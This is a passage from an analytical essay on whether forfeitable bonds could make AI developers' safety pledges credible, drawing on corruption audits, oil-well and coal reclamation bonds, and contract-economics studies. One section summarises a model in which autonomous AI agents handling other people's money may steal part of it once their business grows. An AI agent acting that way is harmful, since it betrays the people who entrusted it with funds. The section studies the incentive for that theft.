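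The audits helped, but much of the theft continued even when an audit was certain. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, mostly faulty procedure, such as missing receipts or informal bidding for contracts. These findings raised suspicion but didn't prove theft. Officials also seem to have shifted to a benefit that the auditors didn't check, since their relatives became more likely to get paid work on the projects. Auditors of an AI developer could similarly find that the company documented a test badly without being able to establish that it broke its pledge.

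A study of hospitals in Buenos Aires, also in Olken's lecture, suggests how inspection and the threat of loss work together. During a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996, the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense. Purchasing officers who were better paid relative to their alternatives, and so had more to lose, clearly obtained lower prices only in the later period, when monitoring had eased. A comparison that ignored the changes in monitoring found no effect of pay. These results roughly fit Becker and Stigler's argument, which implies that a stake matters when there is a real but uncertain chance of losing it.

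Making a bond larger can also make it less likely to be forfeited after a breach. Dickens and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to enforce a punishment that seems out of proportion to the offence, and they suspect this is the main reason employers rarely use bonds. American courts generally treat a contract term as an unenforceable penalty if it takes much more from the party in breach than the other side lost. But when breaches are hard to detect, a bond often has to exceed the damage from any single breach to deter them.

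The developer will also fight harder to keep a larger sum. Suppose an arbiter would find a breach 80% of the time with $3 billion at stake, but only 30% of the time with $6.25 billion at stake, because the developer hires better lawyers and the arbiter demands stronger evidence. The developer's expected loss would fall from $2.4 billion to about $1.9 billion, so more than doubling the bond would make it a weaker deterrent.

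### Wrongful forfeiture

An arbiter may also take the bond of a developer that kept its pledge. A test may have given a misleading result, or the arbiter may read an ambiguous threshold differently from the developer. If f is the chance of this happening, a developer that keeps its pledge expects to lose fB and one that breaks it expects to lose qB. Keeping the pledge pays only if

(q − f)B ≥ G.

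Mistakes therefore make the bond less effective, so it has to be larger, and they impose a cost on developers that did nothing wrong. The following figures assume that G is $5 billion, q is 80% and the bond lasts one year.

| Chance of wrongful forfeiture | Bond needed, in billions of dollars | Honest developer's expected loss, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 6.33 | 63 |
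| 2% | 6.41 | 128 |
| 5% | 6.67 | 333 |
| 10% | 7.14 | 714 |

Suppose a bond behind its pledge is worth $100 million a year to an honest developer, through easier sales and lighter oversight. The developer will post the bond if the arbiter's error rate for honest developers is 1%, but not if it is 2%. The break-even rate is about 1.6%. If the developer dislikes risk, or has to count the cost of tying up the money, it will refuse at a lower rate.

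Employers can partly offset the risk that workers will lose their bonds by mistake. Dickens, Katz and Lang point out that a firm could pay its workers extra for bearing that risk. Nobody has agreed to pay an AI developer for the same risk when it makes a voluntary safety pledge.

Another remedy is to punish only when there is no doubt. Suppose that 30% of breaches leave unmistakable evidence, such as a message ordering staff to skip a required test. If the arbiter acts only on these, honest developers are safe from mistaken punishment, but the bond has to rise to $5 billion/0.3, or almost $17 billion, which even fewer of them can afford.

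### Who receives the money

A holder who profits from forfeiture has a reason to find a breach where there was none. Dickens and colleagues note that an employer holding a worker's bond has a strong incentive to accuse the worker of shirking, and Olken makes the same point about Becker and Stigler's entry fees, which would tempt the state to fire enforcers without cause. American courts have long worried about judges who gain financially from their rulings. 600 Camp's *Misaligned Incentives*, a post on a law blog, lists several rulings on this, including one from 1927 against an Ohio court where the mayor acted as judge and received part of the fine when he convicted someone but nothing when he acquitted.

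One way to reduce the holder's temptation to keep a bond is to choose something valuable to the developer but worthless to the holder. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He should offer the ugly one, because the other ruler will be less tempted to keep her. With money, the closest equivalent is to send the forfeited sum to a third party, as baseball teams do when they give players' fines to charity.

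Dickens and colleagues doubt that sending a forfeited bond to a third party solves the problem. Even if a worker's bond would go to the Red Cross, the employer could threaten to declare a breach unless the worker accepted lower pay or worse conditions. A government that held an AI developer's bond could use the same threat to get early access to a model or a cheaper contract, even if it would receive none of the bond.

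A hostage that is worthless to the holder also has a drawback. In Williamson's model, the $8 hostage both discourages the buyer from cancelling and compensates the supplier for the wasted tools. If the supplier got nothing from a forfeited hostage, it would have to charge about $55 instead of $48, and the buyer's average gain would fall to about $6, less than the $8 the buyer would get with no hostage at all. This matters less for a safety bond, which is mainly meant to deter, but victims of a breach could reasonably complain if the money went elsewhere.

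The opposite danger is that the holder will be too lenient. Mann observes that when forfeiture would cost one side a great deal and give the other little, both do better by striking a deal. A developer about to lose $6 billion could offer a small concession to a holder who gains nothing from taking the bond. Some holders will refuse, to show future borrowers that they enforce forfeiture. But a body that oversees only a few developers may have little chance to build such a record.

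Mann's solution is for the holder to put its reputation at risk. A lender that seizes collateral unfairly will find it harder to attract borrowers, so its reputation serves as a bond that protects the borrower. A developer without any reputation could still post a credible bond, but only with a holder that both the developer and the public trusted.

### Bonds for oil and gas wells

Environmental regulators have used bonds for decades, and their experience shows how these problems turn out in practice. When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it and restore the land. An operator that leaves instead saves roughly the cost of the clean-up, so regulators ask for a bond in advance.

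The best evidence that such requirements can work comes from Texas. In 2001 the state passed a law that made drillers buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to measure what happens when firms can less easily escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. Small firms produced less and their environmental outcomes improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests it may have been doing more harm than good.

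The bonds were small. Texas required $25,000 from an operator with up to 10 wells, $50,000 from one with 11 to 99, and $250,000 from one with 100 or more. An operator with 100 wells therefore put up $2,500 per well, far below the usual cost of plugging one. The insurers' scrutiny probably explains much of the effect. They based each premium on the driller's safety history and ability to pay for damage, so a careless driller paid more every year, long before any forfeiture. The riskiest drillers might not find cover at a price they could afford. Insurers could observe care reasonably well in this case, as Shavell's argument requires, and the companies' safety records made the bonds work better.

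Federal bonds did much worse because nobody kept the amounts up to date. The Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, accepted $10,000 for all of an operator's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all those in a state, and $150,000 for all those in the country. It had set the lease amount in 1960 and the other two in 1951. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau's bonds averaged $2,122 per well. The GAO estimated that cleaning up a well would cost about $20,000 in a low-cost case and $145,000 in a high-cost one.

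An operator with $2,122 at stake and a $20,000 bill ahead can forfeit the stake and leave for about a tenth of what the bill would cost. Lukyanov's borrower without a reputation likewise treats her collateral as something to sell.

In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, abolished the nationwide bond, and arranged to adjust the amounts for inflation. The new administration ordered a review of the rule in February 2025, before operators with existing bonds had to meet the higher minimums. Even the higher minimums would leave large gaps, because they don't depend on how many wells an operator has. If a company has 100 wells in one state, $500,000 comes to $5,000 per well, while the bureau's estimate of the average clean-up cost was about $71,000.

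The shortfall becomes public when companies fail. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies from 2018 to 2020. The drillers had bought $281 million in bonds, which covered less than a fifth of the $1.6 billion they estimated for their environmental liabilities. Another estimate, based on data from the research group Carbon Tracker, put the possible clean-up cost of the companies' 57,000 wells as high as $10.3 billion. Public Citizen campaigns against the industry, but the comparison with the companies' own figures doesn't depend on its judgement.

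Failures also tend to happen at the same time. In 2015, after the oil price collapsed, 44 producers with combined debts of $17.4 billion filed for bankruptcy, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. An insurer or a common fund that could easily cover one failure might not survive dozens at once.

### Coal companies that guaranteed their own promises

DeSmog's *As Fracking Companies Face Bankruptcy, US Regulators Enable Firms to Duck Cleanup* (2019) predicted that shale companies would use bankruptcy to shed their environmental obligations, as coal companies had tried to do. The coal industry's experience is more instructive because its largest companies had put up no money.

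The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires American coal companies to restore the land they mine. Before digging, a company has to post a bond large enough for the regulator to finish the work if the company doesn't. Most companies buy a surety bond, in which an outside insurer promises to pay and can then try to recover the money from the company. But the Act lets state regulators accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay, if the company is financially strong. Under the federal rules, a company could qualify with a credit rating of A or better. It could also qualify with a net worth of at least $10 million, liabilities of no more than 2.5 times its net worth, and more than enough cash and similar assets to cover its short-term debts.

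A company that passed these tests saved the cost of a surety bond and kept its money in the business. The regulator got a second promise from the same company that had already promised to restore the land.

Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the largest US coal producers, relied heavily on self-bonds. Each had borrowed to buy a competitor in 2011, near the top of the market. Then cheap natural gas replaced much of the coal used in power stations, and prices for the coal used in steelmaking fell. In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha it no longer qualified for self-bonding and gave it 90 days to replace $411 million of self-bonds with something more secure. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August, before the deadline. Arch followed in January 2016 and Peabody in April.

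Wyoming had done what its rules required when a company's finances weakened, but by then the demand was almost impossible to meet. Insurers would want collateral from a company in Alpha's condition, and Alpha had little to spare. If the state had pressed for the full amount, it might have forced the company to close, leaving the state with the land to restore and nobody to pay for it. It negotiated instead. In each bankruptcy it obtained the right to be paid ahead of most other creditors, for a fraction of what the company had promised:

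| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Priority claim | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | About $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch | About $486 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Peabody | About $727 million | $127 million | 17% |

Coal prices recovered somewhat in late 2016, and mining continued. Arch left bankruptcy that October and Peabody the following April, and both replaced their self-bonds with surety bonds or other outside backing. The public avoided most of the bill because the mines were still worth running, so the outcome is weak evidence in favour of self-bonds. If demand had kept falling, Wyoming would have had secure claims to about 16% of the money.

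The federal mining regulator began rewriting the self-bonding rules in 2016 but dropped the effort under the next administration. In 2018 the GAO reported that self-bonds still made up about 12% of the $10.2 billion in backing that regulators held for coal mine restoration, and it suggested that Congress abolish them.

A self-bond's value depends on the company's solvency, and the company is most likely to abandon its obligations when it is insolvent. No test of financial strength can fix this. In the earlier example, a true bond of $3 billion still produced an expected loss of $2.4 billion after the shock. If the developer had given a self-bond instead and the shock left it as weak as the coal companies, the holder might recover 16%. The expected loss would fall to about $0.4 billion while the temptation rose to $5 billion. Requiring a company to replace its self-bond when its credit weakens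 doesn't help much, because that is when it has the most trouble raising the money.

### Applying this to AI developers

An AI company's promise to pay a billion dollars if it breaks its pledge would be a self-bond, however rich the company is when it signs. So would a bond made up of the company's own shares, which could lose most of their value in a funding squeeze. A bond is more reliable if it consists of cash, government debt or a guarantee from a company whose finances don't depend on AI. Such a guarantor may be hard to find, since many of the investors and suppliers most willing to guarantee a developer also depend on the AI boom.

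Federal well bonds became inadequate because their dollar amounts stayed fixed for about 60 years. An AI bond could become inadequate within months, because the gain from releasing a leading model depends on revenues that can grow very quickly. The coal case also shows that regulators need to ask for increases while the company is still financially strong. That is politically harder, because a strong company can argue that it doesn't need a larger bond.

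A failed AI developer would leave model weights that its creditors might find valuable, unlike the unwanted wells and mines that bankrupt operators left behind. Whether its pledge to keep a dangerous model secure was kept would then depend on whoever bought the assets. A bond held by an independent party could remain in force through the sale, but the buyer would have none of its own money at stake unless it had to replace the bond with its own.

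In other respects these industries are a poor guide. An engineer can estimate what it costs to plug a well. The operator is tempted to avoid that cost, so the estimate also shows how large the bond should be. A regulator can also see whether the operator has plugged the well. With AI, the gain from an early release has no fixed relation to the harm it might do, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has broken its pledge. Well and coal bonds often failed even though regulators knew roughly how much the bonds needed to cover and could check the result, so an AI bond will need more careful design.

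Nobody can make a comparable estimate of the harm from an AI catastrophe, and no developer could pay for it. A bond therefore can't compensate for the worst outcomes. It could still deter a breach, because the size of bond needed for that depends on G and q, and a developer's sales forecasts give at least some idea of G. A mining bond can serve both purposes, because if it fails to deter the operator, the regulator can still use it to repair the land. But if a developer releases the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, no forfeited sum can recover the copies.

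## Whether a bond strengthens reputation or displaces it

If a developer can afford only part of the bond it would need, its reputation may cover the rest. This assumes that posting a bond doesn't change how people would react to a breach, but it might make them react more strongly or more mildly. Lukyanov argues that collateral gives an honest borrower a way to prove herself. But researchers studying employment and fines have found cases where a formal penalty weakens informal pressure to behave well.

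### From debts to safety pledges

The debt model carries over to AI developers only in part.

| In the debt model | For an AI developer | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | Developer | A developer can rewrite its pledge, but a borrower can't rewrite her debt |
| Lenders | Customers, recruits, investors and governments | Much of the harm from a breach falls on other people |
| Loan | Sales, contracts and lighter oversight that depend on trust | Nobody charges interest on this trust |
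| Repayment | Holding back a dangerous model | Outsiders may be unable to tell whether it happened |
| Collateral | Bond | Cash keeps its value |
| Fall in the asset's price | Rise in the temptation | The temptation has no upper limit |
| Honest type | Developer that never breaks a pledge by choice | A company's leaders and owners can change |
| Default | Breach | The harm may be irreversible |

In the model, the collateral loses value while the debt stays the same, whereas a developer's bond usually keeps its value while a rival's release raises G, the gain from a breach. This difference matters little to a strategic developer, because it compares G with what it would forfeit, whichever of the two has changed. Lukyanov's finding that pledging an asset can be worthwhile even when its price never changes also suggests this.

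A more serious difference is that the borrower knows in advance how much she will owe, while a developer can't know what a pause will cost. A rival might raise that cost far above anything the developer planned for, and even a sincere company may then be unwilling to pause.

The consequences of failure also differ, because lenders can charge in advance for the defaults they expect, while the public can't do the same for safety breaches. If a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model, outsiders learn too late that the developer was the strategic type.

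Lenders also have good reason to judge the risk carefully because they bear it themselves. A developer's customers bear only a tiny part of the risk that its model helps someone make a weapon. An insurer or government that had to pay for some of the harm would behave more like a lender.

### What outsiders learn from a kept pledge

One part of the debt model does carry over. Suppose outsiders think a developer is 40% likely to be honest, and it has posted a bond of $3 billion. Any breach would certainly come to light. Full trust would be worth another $1.5 billion to the developer, and partial trust proportionately less. Lukyanov's reasoning then gives these results:

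| Temptation, in billions of dollars | How often a strategic developer breaks the pledge | Chance that a developer that kept it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | 40% |
| 4 | Two-thirds of the time | 67% |
| 5 | Always | 100% |

As in the debt model, a kept promise reveals nothing in the first row and proves honesty in the last. In the middle row, a strategic developer is indifferent between keeping and breaking its pledge. Keeping it saves the $3 billion bond and earns trust worth $1 billion (two-thirds of $1.5 billion), which together equal the $4 billion the developer could gain from a breach.

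A kept pledge is strong evidence of honesty only if the developer would clearly have gained more than the bond by breaking it. In practice, this makes a developer's record hard to interpret. OpenAI's delay of Astra, for example, would be more informative if outsiders knew what the company gave up by delaying.

The table also shows a conflict between learning about a developer and preventing harm. A bond of more than $5 billion would have prevented a breach in all three rows, but outsiders would have learned nothing about the developer's character. For a promise about catastrophic risks, preventing a breach matters far more than learning about character. Outsiders can learn about character more safely from promises that would do little damage if broken, such as a promise to publish test results by a certain date.

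Posting a bond is weaker evidence than keeping the pledge under pressure. Like the strategic borrower, a strategic developer could post a bond, gain extra sales and lighter oversight, and later forfeit the bond if breaking the pledge became profitable enough.

An honest developer with a middling reputation probably has the most to gain from posting a bond. A developer that everyone already trusts has little need of one, and a developer that almost nobody trusts may get too little in return at first to justify the bond's cost. Between these extremes, a bond can win a developer some business immediately, and the developer can earn more trust by keeping its pledge when that becomes expensive. This reasoning doesn't depend on Lukyanov's less secure claim that such a developer would make no progress without collateral.

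### How a good contract can undermine a promise

*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies a firm that motivates its workers with two bonuses. The first is written into a contract that a court can enforce, and it pays for something measurable, such as the number of repairs. The firm also promises a second bonus for good work in general, which only a supervisor can judge, so workers have to trust the firm to pay it.

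Measurable targets can encourage the wrong behaviour. At the US retailer Sears, mechanics who earned commission on repairs misled customers into paying for unnecessary ones. The welding equipment maker Lincoln Electric pays its workers by the piece, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay comes from a bonus based on management's judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

If the firm refuses to pay a bonus that a worker has earned, workers will accept only written contracts from then on. The firm therefore pays an informal bonus b only if

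(V − V₀)/r ≥ b.

V is the firm's profit per period while workers trust it, V₀ is its profit after it loses their trust, and r is the interest rate per period. If the firm would make a loss without their trust, it closes and V₀ is zero.

A better formal measure can raise both V and V₀. The table applies Baker and colleagues' formulas to a firm where good work is worth $1,000 and r is 8%. Distortion is the variance of the ratio between a worker's effect on the measure and the worker's effect on the firm's value, so it is zero for a perfect measure.

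| Distortion in the formal measure | Profit with the formal bonus alone | Largest informal bonus workers can trust | Profit with the best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable measure | None | $694 | $56 |
| 3.17 | $0 | $737 | $59 |
| 2 | $8 | $560 | $53 |
| 1 | $22 | $80 | $28 |
| 0.5 | $36 | $0 | $36 |
| 0 | $63 | $0 | $63 |

A poor formal measure supports the firm's informal promise to its workers. It adds a little to profit, but not enough to keep the firm in business without their trust, so the firm has more to lose by cheating them. Once the measure improves enough that distortion falls below 3.17, the firm can survive on formal contracts alone. With further improvement, the firm loses less if it loses that trust, so the largest bonus it can credibly promise shrinks. As distortion falls from 3.17 to 1, profit falls by more than half.

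Baker and colleagues found that a firm can sometimes profit by combining formal and informal contracts when neither would be profitable by itself. Suppose distortion is 3 and the firm has to offer workers the equivalent of $23 a period, up from $20 in the table. With only the formal bonus, it would lose about $2 a period. With only an informal bonus of $520, it would earn $41 a period, but a permanent income of $41 is worth $514 at 8% interest, so the firm would rather break its promise and keep the $520. If it uses both, workers can trust a promise of $668 and the firm earns $53 a period.

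For an AI developer, V₀ is the value of the business it could still do after a breach. Suppose a developer has business worth $3 billion and would lose all of it if it lost customers' trust. Then a bond scheme becomes so well respected that customers will buy from any company that posts $1.5 billion, whatever its record. If the developer could break its pledge, post a new bond and keep business worth $2 billion, the damage to its reputation would cost it only $1 billion. Including the forfeited bond, it would lose $2.5 billion, less than the $3 billion it would have lost without the scheme.

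The scheme would have the opposite effect if customers required both a bond and a clean record. The developer would still lose all $3 billion of trust after a breach, so the total at stake would rise to $4.5 billion. If the bond also attracted customers who had previously stayed away, the developer would have even more to lose.

### When parents treated a fine as a price

A formal penalty can also change how people think about the behaviour it punishes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, but some parents came late, so a teacher had to wait with their children. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth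 week, and the other four centres never charged one.

| Weeks | Late pick-ups per week, centres with the fine | Late pick-ups per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled at the centres that charged the fine, and they stayed high after it ended. They changed little at the other centres.

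One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations is that parents learned how lenient the centres were. Nobody had told them what would happen if they were often late, and some may have feared that the centre would exclude their child. Once the centre announced a small fine, parents concluded that nothing worse would follow, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

The other explanation is about social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse. When the centre charged for lateness, they began to see it as a service they could buy. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, call this treating a prohibition as permission in exchange for a price.

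This result may not apply to developers' bonds. Only six centres charged the fine, and it was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They add that many American centres announce much higher charges at the start of the year and seem to have few late parents, although they had not studied this systematically. A bond is closer to the American arrangement, because the developer agrees to it before any breach and can lose a large sum.

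The finding is also less certain than its fame suggests. In later online surveys, people who read about a day-care centre or a tax return said they would break the rules less if there were a fine, and would go back to their original level once it ended. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents, so the surveys don't settle the question.

For AI developers, the two explanations imply different precautions. If people tend to treat a penalty as the worst that can happen, the terms of a bond should make clear that forfeiture doesn't rule out other consequences, such as losing a government contract. If instead payment removes shame, employees' reactions may matter most. A strategic company feels no shame, but its engineers might be more willing to work on an early release if their managers could tell them that the company would pay for it.

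Sending the money to a good cause might make this worse. *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2023) compared fines with damages of the same size in experiments on preventing accidents. People invested less in care under the fines when the money went to socially useful purposes. Perhaps a payment that does some good makes the accident easier to excuse. A developer that forfeited a bond to a safety charity might excuse its breach in a similar way.

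### Contracts and certificates that work alongside trust

Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, surveyed managers whose companies bought information services from outside suppliers. Companies with more detailed contracts also tended to have closer cooperation and more trust with their suppliers, and companies did better when they had both. This is evidence against the idea that a detailed contract always signals distrust. But companies may put more effort into both when a relationship matters to them, so the survey doesn't establish that the contracts created the trust.

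Lazzarini, Miller and Zenger (2004) tested cause and effect more directly in *Order with Some Law*, using a laboratory experiment on trade. Participants could write contracts covering some parts of an exchange but had to rely on each other's goodwill for the rest. Enforcing the covered parts by contract made participants more cooperative on the rest. The contracts helped most when partners were unlikely to trade again and so had little future business to lose by not cooperating.

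A safety bond could likewise cover some failures and leave others to reputation. The developer would forfeit the bond for failures that an arbiter can establish, such as skipping a required test or refusing to admit an auditor. Reputation would have to cover what no contract can fully specify, including whether the testers tried hard to find dangerous behaviour. Requiring the test makes it harder for the developer to avoid looking for such behaviour at all, and an auditor who was present can tell others how seriously the developer took the test.

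Many sellers of trading cards, by contrast, use a certificate in place of a reputation. Kido and Ohtsubo (2026), in *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, analysed 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards. A card's price depends heavily on its condition, which buyers can't check online. Sellers had paid an independent company to grade the card in 4% of listings, had graded it themselves in 33%, and had made no claim about its quality in the remaining 63%.

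Sellers with better reputations were more likely to grade cards themselves, while sellers of valuable cards were more likely to pay for certification. A good reputation raised the price of self-graded cards relative to the market, because buyers had more reason to believe the seller. Certified cards sold for slightly less when the seller had a better reputation, a result Kido and Ohtsubo found hard to explain.

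They modelled the choice by comparing what a dishonest seller gains from a false claim with the damage to the seller's reputation. Let π₀ be the chance that a card with no claim attached is good. If a good card is worth V and a bad one is worth nothing, a seller who passes off a bad card as good gains (1 − π₀)V. Reputation alone keeps claims honest only if a false claim would reduce the reputation's value by at least that much. Sellers with better reputations can therefore make believable claims about more expensive cards, but above some value every seller needs a certificate.

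This is the earlier test L ≥ G in another setting, and it suggests that reputation may be enough for a developer's smaller promises but not for its most expensive ones. Kido and Ohtsubo call reputation and certification complementary because they serve different parts of the market. For a single card, though, the certificate replaces reputation, so the two are substitutes in the sense used for bonds. A grading certificate is also closer to an audit than to a bond, since the seller pays the fee whether honest or not.

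### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

A better reputation gives a developer more to lose from a breach, but it can also give the developer more to gain, because people trust it with more business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses this for sellers and autonomous AI agents that handle other people's money. An agent with a good record attracts more business, and it can either earn a fee on it every period or steal part of the money once and start again with a poor reputation or a new identity.

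Let f be the fee per dollar of business, θ the share an agent can steal, and β the value it places on a dollar next period compared with one now. If reputation changes very slowly, the fees from staying honest are worth f/(1 − β) per dollar. A better reputation therefore makes cheating more tempting when

θ > f/(1 − β).

Suppose f is 6%, θ is 70% and β is 0.9. An agent that handles $1,000 can steal $700 or earn fees worth $600, so stealing brings $100 more before subtracting the cost of starting again. If its reputation grows until it handles $10,000, the difference rises to $1,000 while the cost of starting again stays the same, so an agent that was honest when it was small may then cheat. If the agent is more patient and β is 0.95, the fees on $1,000 are worth $1,200, more than the $700 it could steal, and a better reputation makes it less inclined to cheat.

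A stake that the agent loses if it cheats can reverse the result, making honest work pay more than cheating. Suppose the agent with β of 0.9 must set aside 20% of the money it handles and loses income equal to 3% of the stake each period. On $1,000 of business, cheating brings only $500 after the loss of the stake. Honest work brings $54 a period after the cost of holding the stake, or $540 in all.

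A stake can also do some harm. If holding it costs more than 1 − β per dollar, holding it forever costs more than losing it, so a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business. In the limiting case that Gatta and colleagues solve exactly, this never makes an agent cheat that would otherwise have stayed honest, provided that honest work remains profitable. They also find that a larger stake leads agents that always stay honest to put less effort into good service, because each extra customer requires them to set aside more money and so brings less profit.

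AI developers probably don't face the first problem. In the earlier examples, a developer valued each year at three-quarters of the year before, so 1 − β would be 0.25, and tying up money in a bond cost it four percentage points a year. That cost would have to rise more than sixfold to exceed 0.25. The effect on effort is a more realistic concern if the bond grows with the developer's sales, because the developer then earns less from each new customer and has less reason to pay for the careful work that attracts customers.

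The central result also applies to developers, although they don't steal their customers' money. A developer that hospitals and governments trust can sell a new model more widely on its first day, so it gains more from releasing early. During a funding squeeze, it may also care less about future income (a lower β). A trusted company in trouble could therefore be more dangerous than its record suggests, and a bond that was large enough when the company was small may no longer deter it.

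Well-known developers can't easily disappear and return under a new name, as the agents in the model can, but this doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally attractive in more situations when an agent could keep its identity and part of its reputation than when it had to start again with almost none. A developer that breaks a safety pledge will still have a record of making useful products, and many of its customers may care mainly about that.

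### What to expect from AI developers

A bond is most likely to strengthen a developer's reputation if an independent arbiter decides on forfeiture and publishes the reasons, because customers and legislators could then rely on a finding they would struggle to reach themselves. They would also need to keep responding to the breach after the developer had paid. Lazzarini and colleagues' result is most likely to hold when the bond covers clear duties, such as giving auditors access, that support a broader promise.

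A bond is more likely to displace reputation if a developer can forfeit a modest sum in a private settlement and then post another bond on the same terms. Customers who rely on the bond may stop asking about the company's record, as Baker and colleagues' argument implies, and the company's own staff may come to see the payment as the cost of an early release. Both effects can occur even when the bond is well enforced, because an arbiter who takes the money every time could still make breaches seem ordinary.

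Some bonds will have little effect on reputation, for instance because few customers know about them. Such a bond adds to what the developer would lose by breaking its pledge. If customers already ignore safety breaches, a bond also has little reputation to displace. The events of 2026 gave no clear sign of a large penalty for weakening a pledge, so for some developers the risk of displacement may be small compared with the benefit of having any money at stake.

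The size of the bond required depends on how much posting it changes the reputational loss from a breach. After the shock in the earlier example, the developer had a reputation worth $2 billion and needed a bond of $4.25 billion, if the bond left that reputation unchanged. If posting the bond halved the reputational loss from a breach, the requirement would rise to $5.25 billion. If a public finding raised the loss to $3 billion, a bond of $3.25 billion would be enough. It would be unwise to assume the lowest figure until there is evidence from real bonds.

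## Writing a bond that works with reputation

Suppose the developer that made the biological weapons pledge in January decides to back it with a bond. The drafter should define the trigger first, because it determines who can judge a breach, and the choices of trigger and judge both affect how large the bond has to be.

### The trigger

The easiest trigger to enforce is an event that anyone can check. For example, the developer could forfeit the bond if it releases a model before an outside auditor has published a signed report on it. Checking this only requires comparing the two dates, so almost every breach would lead to forfeiture and an honest developer would run little risk of losing its money by mistake. However, a worthless report would satisfy the terms as well as a thorough one.

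A trigger can instead depend on a judgement, such as whether the developer released the model without "adequate safeguards". Such a trigger would cover a dangerous model even if it had passed every procedure. But experts can honestly disagree about what is adequate, and Anthropic found its own thresholds much less clear than it had expected. With billions of dollars at stake, the developer would contest every doubtful point.

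For most pledges, it is better to make a missing auditor's report the trigger and have the auditor judge in the report whether the model meets the pledge. The auditor would also have to describe its tests and say how much time and access it had. The developer then has to convince the auditor before release, so any doubt delays the release. If a panel instead had to prove afterwards that the safeguards were inadequate, doubt would favour the developer. The terms should also make it a breach to mislead the auditor or hide a test result, because otherwise the developer could get an honest report based on false information.

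A late report must not count as approval. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a proposed framework that would allow this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if it missed a deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. A bond should instead bar release until the auditor has reported. Since this gives a slow auditor a lot of power, the terms could name a second auditor to take over after, say, 60 days.

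Definitions borrowed from statutes can leave gaps. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A bond trigger that used this definition would miss heavy internal use of a dangerous model, which was the main concern when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. The Act also counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, has no such condition. A bond behind a promise to secure the weights should follow the federal bill's wording, because the promise has failed as soon as the weights are stolen.

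The developer also controls most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states, would make developers keep test results and other records for at least six years, and would let a court infer that any records they could not produce were unfavorable to them. A bond can include a similar rule: if the log of a required test is missing, the developer would have to show that it ran the test.

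The auditor's record will show whether this kind of trigger is working. An auditor that has never asked for a delay, or that signs within days of getting access, is probably not testing very hard. With a judgement trigger, the more likely failure is that complaints are filed but never ruled on.

### The judge, the holder and the recipient

No single organisation should judge the breach, hold the money and receive it. The auditor shouldn't be the judge either, because some complaints will be about whether its own report was sound.

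A court is the most trusted judge and publishes its reasons, but it may take years. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes the same problem with catastrophe bonds, which are loans that investors lose if a specified disaster happens. Paying out when a measurable event occurs is faster than waiting for a court award but less accurate, since the payout may not match the real damage. As a compromise, the paper suggests moving the money into escrow when the event occurs and paying it out once a court has confirmed liability. A safety bond could work similarly. If the developer releases a model without a report, the holder would immediately stop all refunds, and the judge would have a fixed time to decide on forfeiture.

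A government agency could rule faster. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. But a government may also be the developer's customer and want the model early, which is a serious objection where the defence ministry has a contract with the company.

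An independent panel is probably the best choice for a voluntary bond. The developer could appoint one member and a public body another, and those two could choose the chair. All three should receive the same fee whatever they decide. They also need something to lose. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the organisations that verify the largest developers' safety measures. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified were found to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Panel members could likewise lose their appointments if a later review found that they had ignored clear evidence.

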